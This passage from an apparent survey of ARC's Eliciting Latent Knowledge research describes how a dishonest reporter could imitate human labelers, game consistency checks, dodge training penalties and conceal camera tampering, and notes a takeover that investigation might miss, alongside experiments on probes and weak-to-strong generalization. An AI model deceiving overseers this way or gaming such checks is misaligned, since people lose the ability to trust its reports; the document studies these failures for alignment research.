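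When X is present, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predictor's scenes, although people would expect 2%. For each scene where it looks safe, the simulator gives the answer people would give, which is that either the vault stopped the robber or the sensors were tampered with. People would consider these equally likely, and both together a strange coincidence. The translator reports the predictor's own result, in which the two events are unrelated. The probabilities for 10,000 scenes with X are as follows.

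| What happened, according to the reporter | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, and the diamond is gone | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| No tampering, and the diamond is safe | 51 | 2,463 |
| Tampering, and the diamond is safe | 49 | 25 |
| No tampering, and the diamond is gone | 5,049 | 5,049 |

The simulator reports tampering in 2,488 scenes and a safe diamond in 2,488. The two reports would coincide in about 619 scenes if they were unrelated, but they coincide in only 25. ARC puts the overlap at 0.5%, which is its share of the scenes where the diamond looks safe, not of all scenes with X. The translator's two events coincide 49 times, as often as expected by chance.

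The simulator's odd correlation comes from applying people's reasoning to footage they didn't expect. If the diamond actually looked safe in only 2% of scenes with X, the simulator's answers would be unrelated too. People can work out which direction of correlation to penalize, even without understanding X, by comparing how often the diamond looks safe with how often they expected it to.

A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them. It searches for features like X that would produce a suspicious correlation, then shifts its answers the other way while still fitting the footage. To choose the direction, it has to find out whether the diamond looks safe more or less often than people expect. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several other scenes with X, which could easily take longer than translating one scene.

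ARC replies that a much smaller model could find the same errors. If the human's model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10^12 *N*, the reporter might use an intermediate model of size 2*N*. If running time is proportional to size, a billion runs of the intermediate model would take 0.2% as long as one run of the predictor.

A commenter doubted that an intermediate model only twice the size of the human's could find most of the errors. It might represent the memory trick, but a predictor half a trillion times larger would presumably represent many tricks that it didn't. On scenes with those tricks, the reporter would leave the suspicious correlations in place and fail the checks. The response was that the predictor may not forecast much better than the intermediate model, that a rough guess is enough to remove most of a correlation, and that the largest disagreements with people are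 probably the easiest to find. Neither side had evidence about how many errors the intermediate model would catch.

The share of consistency checks a dishonest reporter must pass to beat an honest translator depends on how heavily training penalizes failed checks relative to running time. Suppose each failed check adds one point to the penalty, and the translator's extra running time adds 0.2 points per check. If the translator passes every check, the dishonest reporter gets a lower penalty when it passes more than 80% of them. If the penalty for a failed check is ten times as large, it has to pass more than 98%. But people are also wrong about some real correlations, and an honest translator fails the checks based on those mistakes. If it fails 3% of all checks, a faster reporter that fails fewer than 3% gets a lower penalty however heavily people weight consistency.

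Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth, with no preference for simple or fast reporters, which seems implausible. They also expect that in some cases a reporter could find the cheat quickly, because the checks depend mostly on the human's model. They consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might let the translator use much less computation than a cheating reporter.

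### Penalizing a built-in model of people

The simulator has to contain the human's model, so several contest entries proposed detecting and penalizing that model. One method trains an auxiliary model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's internal activations, and penalizes the reporter if the auxiliary model succeeds. Another measures how much the reporter would have to change to become a good predictor of people.

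The honest reporter also gives the answers people would give on training scenes, so these methods need a test that separates predicting people from answering well. The Alignment Research Center suggests using cases where people are unsure, or asking how confident people would be. These methods might still penalize the honest reporter somewhat, because definitions of human concepts also help predict people.

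An entry called the "mind-blindness" strategy trains a separate human simulator to predict how people would explain their answers. Training penalizes the reporter when a detector can predict that simulator's activations from the reporter's. A reporter that only appeared bad at predicting people would still be penalized if its activations contained the relevant information. ARC objects that, under all of these methods, a disguised simulator could pass the test and still be simpler and faster than the translator.

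The 2021 report also proposed penalizing a reporter for working with too many predictors, because a simulator, unlike a translator, still works when the predictor's internals change. To estimate how general a reporter is, the training procedure searches for the simplest alternative predictor that still yields plausible answers from the reporter, and compares it with the real predictor.

A simulator can avoid this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. The check requires a description of the predictor, and if that description takes a trillion bits, it cancels the simulator's advantage in length. But the rules of the Game of Life fit in 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbors. The penalty therefore works worst for predictors with simple laws and enormous numbers of parts. ARC thinks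 the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which it says appears to be the typical case.

### Making a switch to simulation costly

People could also start with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then train a series of slightly larger predictors, each with its own reporter. They would penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. Switching from translation to simulation would require adding the human's whole model at once.

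In the earlier invented example, the first translator takes 10 million bits and the simulator takes 42 million. If each new predictor adds a million bits to the translation, the translator takes 110 million bits after 100 steps, far more than the simulator. But switching to the simulator would not have saved bits at any single step, because updating the translator always took one million bits and replacing it would have taken 42 million.

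ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of forecasting. For instance, it might first model gliders in the Game of Life and later begin to model cells. If translating the new method takes 50 million bits, simulating people on scenes that use it takes fewer. Training could then produce a reporter that translates where the predictor uses the old method and simulates where it uses the new one. Making the predictors more similar to each other may not prevent this. A predictor can average in a new method with very little weight at first, but the reporter needs the complete translation to translate that method at all.

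### Hiding the footage

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among the entrants who proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. In one version, a model turns the state into a summary sufficient to answer many questions, while another model tries to reconstruct the footage from the summary. Training penalizes the summary if the reconstruction succeeds. The reporter then lacks the observations it would need to simulate a human labeler.

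The compressor could get around this by doing the simulation itself. It would use the footage to work out how people would answer every question, then store only those answers. The summary would repeat people's mistakes, and nobody could reconstruct anything from it beyond what the answers imply. It could also be shorter than a summary suited to translation, because it would omit everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

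To make the summary as short as possible, the compressor has to give likely combinations of answers shorter codes than unlikely ones. With 300 yes-or-no questions, it can't list every combination, but it could encode the answers one at a time, using the probability of each given those before it. That takes 300 inferences in the human's model, whereas a plain simulator that answers one question needs only one. This still takes little computation if inference is easy, but if inference is hard, the compressor has to do it hundreds of times.

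ARC concedes that it isn't clear whether the ideal version of this cheat is feasible, and that the rule does seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. To defeat the rule, the breaker has to make the additional pessimistic assumption that there is an approximation that takes little computation. In practice, ARC expects the best compressor to do something like translation in some places and imitate people in others.

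### Thinking through an imitated human

The rules so far don't affect the predictor's forecasts. In *ELK Proposal*, Alex Turner makes accurate forecasting depend on translation. Turner assumes access to a network that perfectly imitates how a human labeler reasons, and freezes it so that training can't change it. The predictor runs for part of its allotted time, and then an encoder writes the predictor's state into this imitated human. The imitated human reasons for a while, a decoder converts the result back, and the predictor finishes the forecast. At the end, the encoder writes the final state into the imitated human again, and a small reporter reads off the answer.

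Suppose the imitated human gets 400 of the 1,000 available steps. If the encoder works out what the labeler would conclude and writes those conclusions in, the 400 steps only repeat reasoning the encoder has already done, so the system in effect forecasts with 600 steps. If the encoder instead translates the predictor's findings, the imitated human can use its steps to reason from them, which should improve the forecasts. Duplicating the inference therefore makes the simulator's forecasts less accurate.

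An encoder might translate honestly in the middle of the forecast and simulate people only at the end, just before a question. To prevent this, Turner would randomize the time of the hand-off and the imitated human's share of the steps. The imitated human would also reason for a random number of steps before the reporter reads the answer. The encoder should then be unable to distinguish helping with a forecast from helping with a question. After training, people could give all the forecasting steps to the predictor and use the imitated human only for questions.

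Evan Hubinger found a counterexample that Turner accepts. The encoder could work out what extra, imaginary cameras in the vault would show, and give the imitated human those views. In training, this would help about as much as honest translation. But a sophisticated enough plan could fool the imaginary cameras too, and the imitated human would then believe the diamond was safe when the predictor had determined that it was gone. It isn't obvious that this encoder would need little computation, since it has to construct new views from the predictor's state, but nothing in the training puts it at a disadvantage.

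Leo Gao suggested that translation may take more resources than simulation when the predictor is sophisticated. An encoder might then do better to simulate the labeler, write in the answers that training rewards, and store its own calculations in the rest of the simulated human's network.

In ARC's counterexample to this family of proposals, the encoder could describe a room with a computer in the corner whose output is crucial to what happens next. The imitated human would then spend its time working out what the computer will print, which would be whatever calculation the predictor needed. This would use the extra computation effectively, but the description would contain almost no information about the vault. Turner thinks there is about a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

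### Translation learned as a shortcut

Some of these dishonest reporters probably do a good deal of translation. For example, the reporter that stops early has to recognize, from the predictor's intermediate variables, both a diamond that is certain to stay and a camera that is certain to show one. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make use of this translation. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better rules would typically produce a reporter that searches for the quickest way to reach each answer, with translation as one of its methods. Such a reporter would still give wrong answers whenever one of its other shortcuts failed, but it would have learned to translate, and people might be able to extract that part.

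If people knew the other shortcuts, extracting the translator would be fairly simple. In the robber example, people could supply the shortcut "stop once it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe" and train a second component to work alongside it. If translation is part of the strategy with the lowest penalty, the second component lowers the penalty most by learning to find the diamond in the scenes that the shortcut doesn't settle. People could then remove the shortcut and keep the translator.

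People usually won't know the shortcuts in advance, because these depend on the predictor, the human's model and the training data. ARC suggests imitative generalization, which searches for information that would help a person do a task instead of training a network to do the task directly. Here the task would be to score as well as possible under the training rule. The search might find a dictionary for the predictor's variables, along with tricks for answering faster. The person could then use the dictionary to give true answers and ignore the tricks. For this to work, the search has to find good strategies about as well as ordinary training does. It also has to present them in a form a person can use, which may take more computation.

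A rule could therefore be useful even if the translator isn't the reporter it penalizes least, as long as the least penalized dishonest reporter has to use translation as one of its steps. People could then try to extract the translation from that reporter, whereas a simulator that needs only the footage contains no translation to extract.

If ARC had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, it would train many reporters under different combinations of these rules and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A dishonest reporter is most likely to fail by repeating what people would believe, so a warning that people wouldn't have raised on their own deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with each other. Christiano and colleagues thought these methods could plausibly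 work in practice for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to contain optimizers of their own.

### From reporters to explanations

The approach that most interested ARC in 2021, also one of the vaguest, would judge a reporter by why its answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11, and both the translator's and the simulator's answers will fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because the predictor itself connects the two facts. In the simplest case, one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight joins them. The simulator's answers fit because it searches for stories in which objects stay where they are.

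A full explanation of why the simulator's answers are consistent would have to show how the predictor produces regular footage and then how inference turns that footage back into a consistent story. This could be longer than the explanation for the translator, even when the simulator itself is shorter and faster. Penalizing the length of the explanation might then select the translator where penalties on the reporter's own length and running time fail. But ARC had no precise definition of a "reason" and no algorithm for finding one.

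ARC later developed this idea into mechanistic anomaly detection. People would find an explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond on ordinary nights. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the footage. If the diamond appears on screen because of a hacked camera, the usual explanation fails and people can reject the plan. This doesn't require a reporter trained on human answers, so what matters is how much computation it takes to find the explanation, not how much it takes to simulate labelers.

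In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganized its research around a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. ARC's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* summarizes it as the claim that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's internal structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

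Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and set out its plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better training objective. The plan assumes that good explanations exist, which he considers very likely, and that finding one isn't much harder than training the network was, which he considers less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 2026, he says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

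In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that a successful explanation could let people estimate how likely it is that something would look badly wrong if they investigated. The estimate would rise when an AI system began trying to take over, unless the investigation would miss the takeover. A forecast of what investigators would find therefore has the same weakness as a human simulator. To avoid it, people would have to ask about the causes of what they observe. Christiano says ARC hasn't spent much time on this lately because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

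## What experiments show about imitating human judgments

No experiment has settled whether a reporter attached to a superhuman predictor would learn to simulate its labelers. A direct test would require questions that the predictor can answer but people can't check, so nobody could score the reporter's answers. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as models they have trained to give wrong answers to questions with known answers, or weak models that stand in for human teachers. The closest studies measure individual resource requirements, such as how many parameters it takes to read a fact from a model or how much training it takes to copy a teacher's mistakes, rather than comparing the length or running time of two complete reporters.

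### Reading out what a model knows

The nearest thing to a working reporter is an activation oracle, a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in plain language. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. In one test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained a model to play Taboo, in which it hints at a secret word such as "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named the word. Oracles also recovered biographical facts that researchers had trained into a model and that didn't appear in the text the model was reading.

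*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle as a copy of the base model with a low-rank update (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a much smaller set of trainable ones. If we count the base model as given, the oracle therefore has a short description. It isn't especially fast, because each answer requires a pass through a network as large as the one it explains.

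The base model also contains a lot of information about how people reason, so an update of similar size might turn it into a simulator of labelers. The Taboo test doesn't measure whether training would favor such a simulator, because it has no mistaken labelers to imitate. It shows that translation can be short for a concept that the model and its questioners share. Such a concept is also easy to recover in other ways. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced the Taboo model in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* and recovered its word both by inspecting its internals and by methods that used only its outputs.

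*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from Taboo models can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so more training doesn't always make an oracle better at reading activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate explainer, and cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. If that evidence holds up, weight sharing could reduce the computation needed for the translator as well as the simulator.

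### The truth about Bob's answers

In an older experiment, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Bob's errors follow simple rules. For example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words like "not" and "never".

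The researchers then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. A probe that fits Alice's answers might be detecting the truth or just the model's upcoming output, and testing it on Bob's prompts distinguishes the two. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On average, probes trained to give Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

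In the models with seven billion parameters, each probe has only about 8,000 weights, because each layer has 4,096 activations and the best method used two sets of them. The low-rank update that taught such a model to answer as both Alice and Bob has roughly 20 million parameters. But the researchers chose that size in advance, and a much smaller update might have taught Bob's rules. The reverse test also suggests that a probe can read errors as well as truths, since probes trained on Bob's wrong answers didn't switch to the model's output when the researchers moved them to Alice's prompts. So the experiment shows that a small probe can read the truth, but not that copying simple errors takes more parameters.

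Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. ARC's penalty on late variables relies on a similar order, in which the predictor computes the facts before it computes what people will see. But the researchers in this experiment had added the errors to models that could already answer correctly. A predictor trained from the start to forecast people might compute their conclusions much earlier.

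The truth was easier to read from the models when the researchers trained them with low-rank updates than when they trained all the weights. Varying the wording of the questions made it harder to read, but ending each prompt with the same question about factual correctness largely fixed that. On questions about capital cities and authors, the models barely learned to answer differently as Bob, so copying a wrong labeler isn't always easy.

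### Probes that find someone's opinion

If labels tempt a reporter to copy the labelers, researchers could try to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, looks for a probe that treats a statement and its negation consistently. If *p*⁺ is the probability the probe gives when the answer is "yes" and *p*⁻ the probability when it is "no", training minimizes

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

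The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from always answering 50%. The researchers hoped that few features of a model other than its knowledge would meet both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring both terms of the loss to zero. For example, the feature could be whether someone called Alice likes a film. If *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0 when she does, and the values are swapped when she doesn't, both terms are always zero.

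They also showed that this happens in practice. They added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not state her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

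A linear probe for Alice's opinion has as many parameters as one for the truth, so limiting a probe's size wouldn't separate them. The probes picked up whichever feature was more prominent in the activations. But Alice's opinion was just a coin flip in one experiment and a one-line rule in the other, so the model had no human reasoning to reproduce. Farquhar and colleagues add that the film-review probes may not have tracked an opinion at all, since checking whether two words in the prompt match would give the same result. They still expect the problem to persist, because features that represent other people's beliefs help predict text and are about as consistent as knowledge.

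Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) followed this up with more methods and newer models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained some probes on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. This is closer to how ARC would train a reporter. For math problems, they chose one of two solutions at random and added a distracting feature, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with the solution. For political statements, the methods had to identify factual accuracy when the speaker's political leaning was more prominent. Most methods found the more prominent feature, and none was reliable. Combining several probes, or mixing easy labels with unsupervised training, helped only partly.

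The same study varied how many of the training examples were harmless. In one task, a probe had to recognize malicious computer commands after training on a set that was 99% or even 100% safe. A vault's owners would face a similar imbalance, because nobody tampers with the vault on most nights. All the existing methods that Canavan and colleagues tested did significantly worse on the study's new datasets than on ones without such difficulties.

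### What models represent about other people's beliefs

A reporter can simulate labelers with a short pointer only if the predictor represents people's beliefs somewhere easy to find. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by Zhu and colleagues on two models with about seven billion parameters. They gave the models stories in which a character believes something false, then trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The models represented the character's belief separately from what was true in the story. Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that these representations affect the models' answers, including on tasks other than the one used to train the probes.

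So a short readout can already recover someone's belief from models far below superhuman ability, though it seems less dependable than a readout of the facts. According to the same survey, Bortoletto and colleagues found that a model's representation of what really happened stays fairly stable when the prompt changes, while its representation of a character's belief shifts even when the changes shouldn't matter. A reporter that used the belief might therefore need more training data to work across many scenes. This disadvantage may not last, because belief representations became more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

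*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) claims that a model stores what someone believes and what is true in the same place, and tells them apart by how it routes information there. If that is true of predictors in general, a small change could switch a reporter from giving the truth to giving someone's belief, and neither kind of reporter would be much shorter to specify than the other.

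Older mistakes on belief tests suggest that the difficult step of the simulation is, in ARC's terms, working out the person's observations. In a classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Tomer Ullman's 2023 variant, in which the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed the altered ones because it didn't recognize that the person could see what was inside. Later work traced many such errors to a weak grasp of how the world works, not to an inability to represent beliefs. If labelers only watch footage, the simulator doesn't need to work out what they see, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-3.5. Inferring what a person in these stories expects from what they see is also far easier than reasoning about a hacked camera.

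### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested imitation directly, with small models in place of human teachers. They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The student could learn to predict the teacher, mistakes included, or to do the task as well as it was able. The measure of success is

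share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. In an image experiment, for example, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it. When predicting which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

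Students copied some mistakes, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. This is some evidence against the idea that imitation gets easier as the predictor grows. It's weak evidence about imitating humans, because nobody had trained these models to predict weaker models, whereas a future predictor will probably have learned a great deal about people. Burns and colleagues make this point and warn that their results may be too optimistic.

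In the same experiment, when the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. It seems to have learned the task first and the teacher's errors only with more training. Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. With unlimited data, a student trained to fit the teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly.

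Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, which is close to ARC's crude penalty on description length. Weight decay pushes weights toward zero, much as a penalty on their squares does. They found no significant improvement, and restricting the student to a low-rank update didn't help either. They suggest such measures may matter more when the student can easily imitate the teacher.

The most helpful change was a term in the training loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they disagreed with the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained this way copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

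### Changing the price of imitation

In the experiments most relevant to ARC's argument, Burns and colleagues varied how easily a student could predict its teacher's errors. In one, the teacher and student were both linear probes on the same model, but the teacher could use only some of the features. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

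They then combined systematic and random errors by adding random mistakes to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's accuracy before the mistakes were added. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as a human simulator would.

In the extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's label into the question, with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then imitate the teacher by copying one word. The student recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The reward for confidence raised the average to only 4.6%, with wide variation between tasks.

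This supports the conditional part of ARC's claim, that when the labeler is very easy to simulate, training produces a simulator, even in a model that could do better. But the researchers deliberately made imitation easy, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to simulate people. Outside these controlled cases, the errors came from small language models. These errors were more complicated than Bob's rules, but they didn't come from human reasoning.

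Another result suggests that training a student on a teacher's often-wrong labels can still make correct answers easier to extract from the student's activations. Burns and colleagues trained a student on flawed labels, then used correct labels to train a linear probe on its activations. The probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a probe on the model before that training and 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. So a flawed reporter may contain a good part of the translation, as ARC hoped, though the researchers needed correct labels to find it.

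### Learning to predict real people

Human errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds that Burns and colleagues combined. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) criticizes treating labeling errors as random noise. It separates errors caused by ambiguous items, by an annotator's consistent tendencies, and by momentary lapses. A student model with enough data could average out the lapses but not the tendencies. Canavan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models trained on flawed human labels imitated human mistakes. They also cite work in which training on human ratings made models more convincing but not more accurate.

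Harris and colleagues try to solve this problem using the model's knowledge of evaluators. During training they tell the model how good the oversight behind each judgment is, and in deployment they ask for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. The model might then extrapolate to someone who makes no mistakes, or it might simulate an unusually careful labeler, who would still be wrong about anything the evidence doesn't reveal.

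Language models don't automatically predict people well. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) used a model in place of readers who answer questions before and after reading science news. A model that simply answered the questions was far too accurate and never responded "I don't know." To resemble human readers, it needed an added "I don't know" option and other ways to express uncertainty. Its answers then matched the overall pattern of human answers much better than they matched people's answers to particular questions.

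Training on human data helps models imitate human judgments, but not always by much. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated users' and real people's ratings of 459 conversations about documents. The correlation was 0.07 when researchers only prompted the model to act as a user, and 0.27 after training. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a study in which a model's raw predictions recovered 39% of the effect that different headlines had on readers of the website Upworthy.

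These figures reflect real human judgment, but they probably exaggerate how hard it would be for ARC's simulator to predict labels. People differ in which headlines they click and how they rate a chatbot, while labelers watching the same footage will mostly agree about the diamond. The simulator also has to match only people's labels, not their reasoning. This distinction comes up in a dispute over Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that nobody has given people the text-only version of the experiments that Centaur received, so Centaur's success doesn't show that it works as a human mind does. A reporter with the same success would fit its labels whether or not it worked that way.

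### Chess

Unlike the other experiments, those on chess involve a subject where machines are clearly superhuman and people have left records of millions of decisions. The mistakes in these records come from real human reasoning. Chess is still only an analogy for a reporter that simulates human labelers, because researchers score a model on whether it predicts the move a person chose, not on whether it reports an engine's evaluation. Both players also see the whole board, so there are no hidden observations to extract.

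Skidanov (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, notes that chess engines able to beat the best grandmasters still have trouble predicting ordinary players' moves. A predictor like these engines would have no built-in model of people for a reporter to use, so a reporter that simulated human labelers would have to learn about people from the labels.

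A simulator would also have to learn which people to imitate. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the Maia chess models, sorts games by the players' ratings and aims for a separate model for each skill level. Players of different skill choose different moves in the same position, so no single prediction can match them all. If a vault's labelers varied as much in skill, a simulator would need a longer description to fit all their labels, unless it could treat skill as one adjustable setting.

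Predicting a human chess move takes surprisingly little computation, even though strong players look several moves ahead. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested Allie, a model of human play, with and without a similar search. Allie predicted 55.7% of moves without search and 55.9% with it, each give or take 0.1 points. Maia, another model, scored 51.6% on the same test. Without search, Allie was thus about four points more accurate than Maia, while adding search improved Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Jacob and colleagues had also found an improvement from search in 2022, according to the study.

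Methods that need much less computation also capture some of the pattern. The method in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) predicts moves from short sequences of earlier ones, using separate statistics for seven levels of skill, and runs fast enough to follow a game live.

These results suggest that a trained network can often predict the outcome of human reasoning without repeating it. Such a learned shortcut would undermine the argument from slow inference. But the best model still got about 44% of moves wrong. Some of those errors must come from players' inconsistency, and others may come from positions where the player calculated deeply and a quick guess fails. We can't separate the two using an average over all moves. ARC's argument depends on the difficult cases, where search could improve predictions much more than it does on average.

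Burns and colleagues ran the chess experiment closest to ARC's actual training problem. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles that people find easy, those rated below a cutoff that varied from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models got better at puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. The experiment had no flawed labeler to imitate, so human simulation can't explain why the models didn't improve on hard puzzles.
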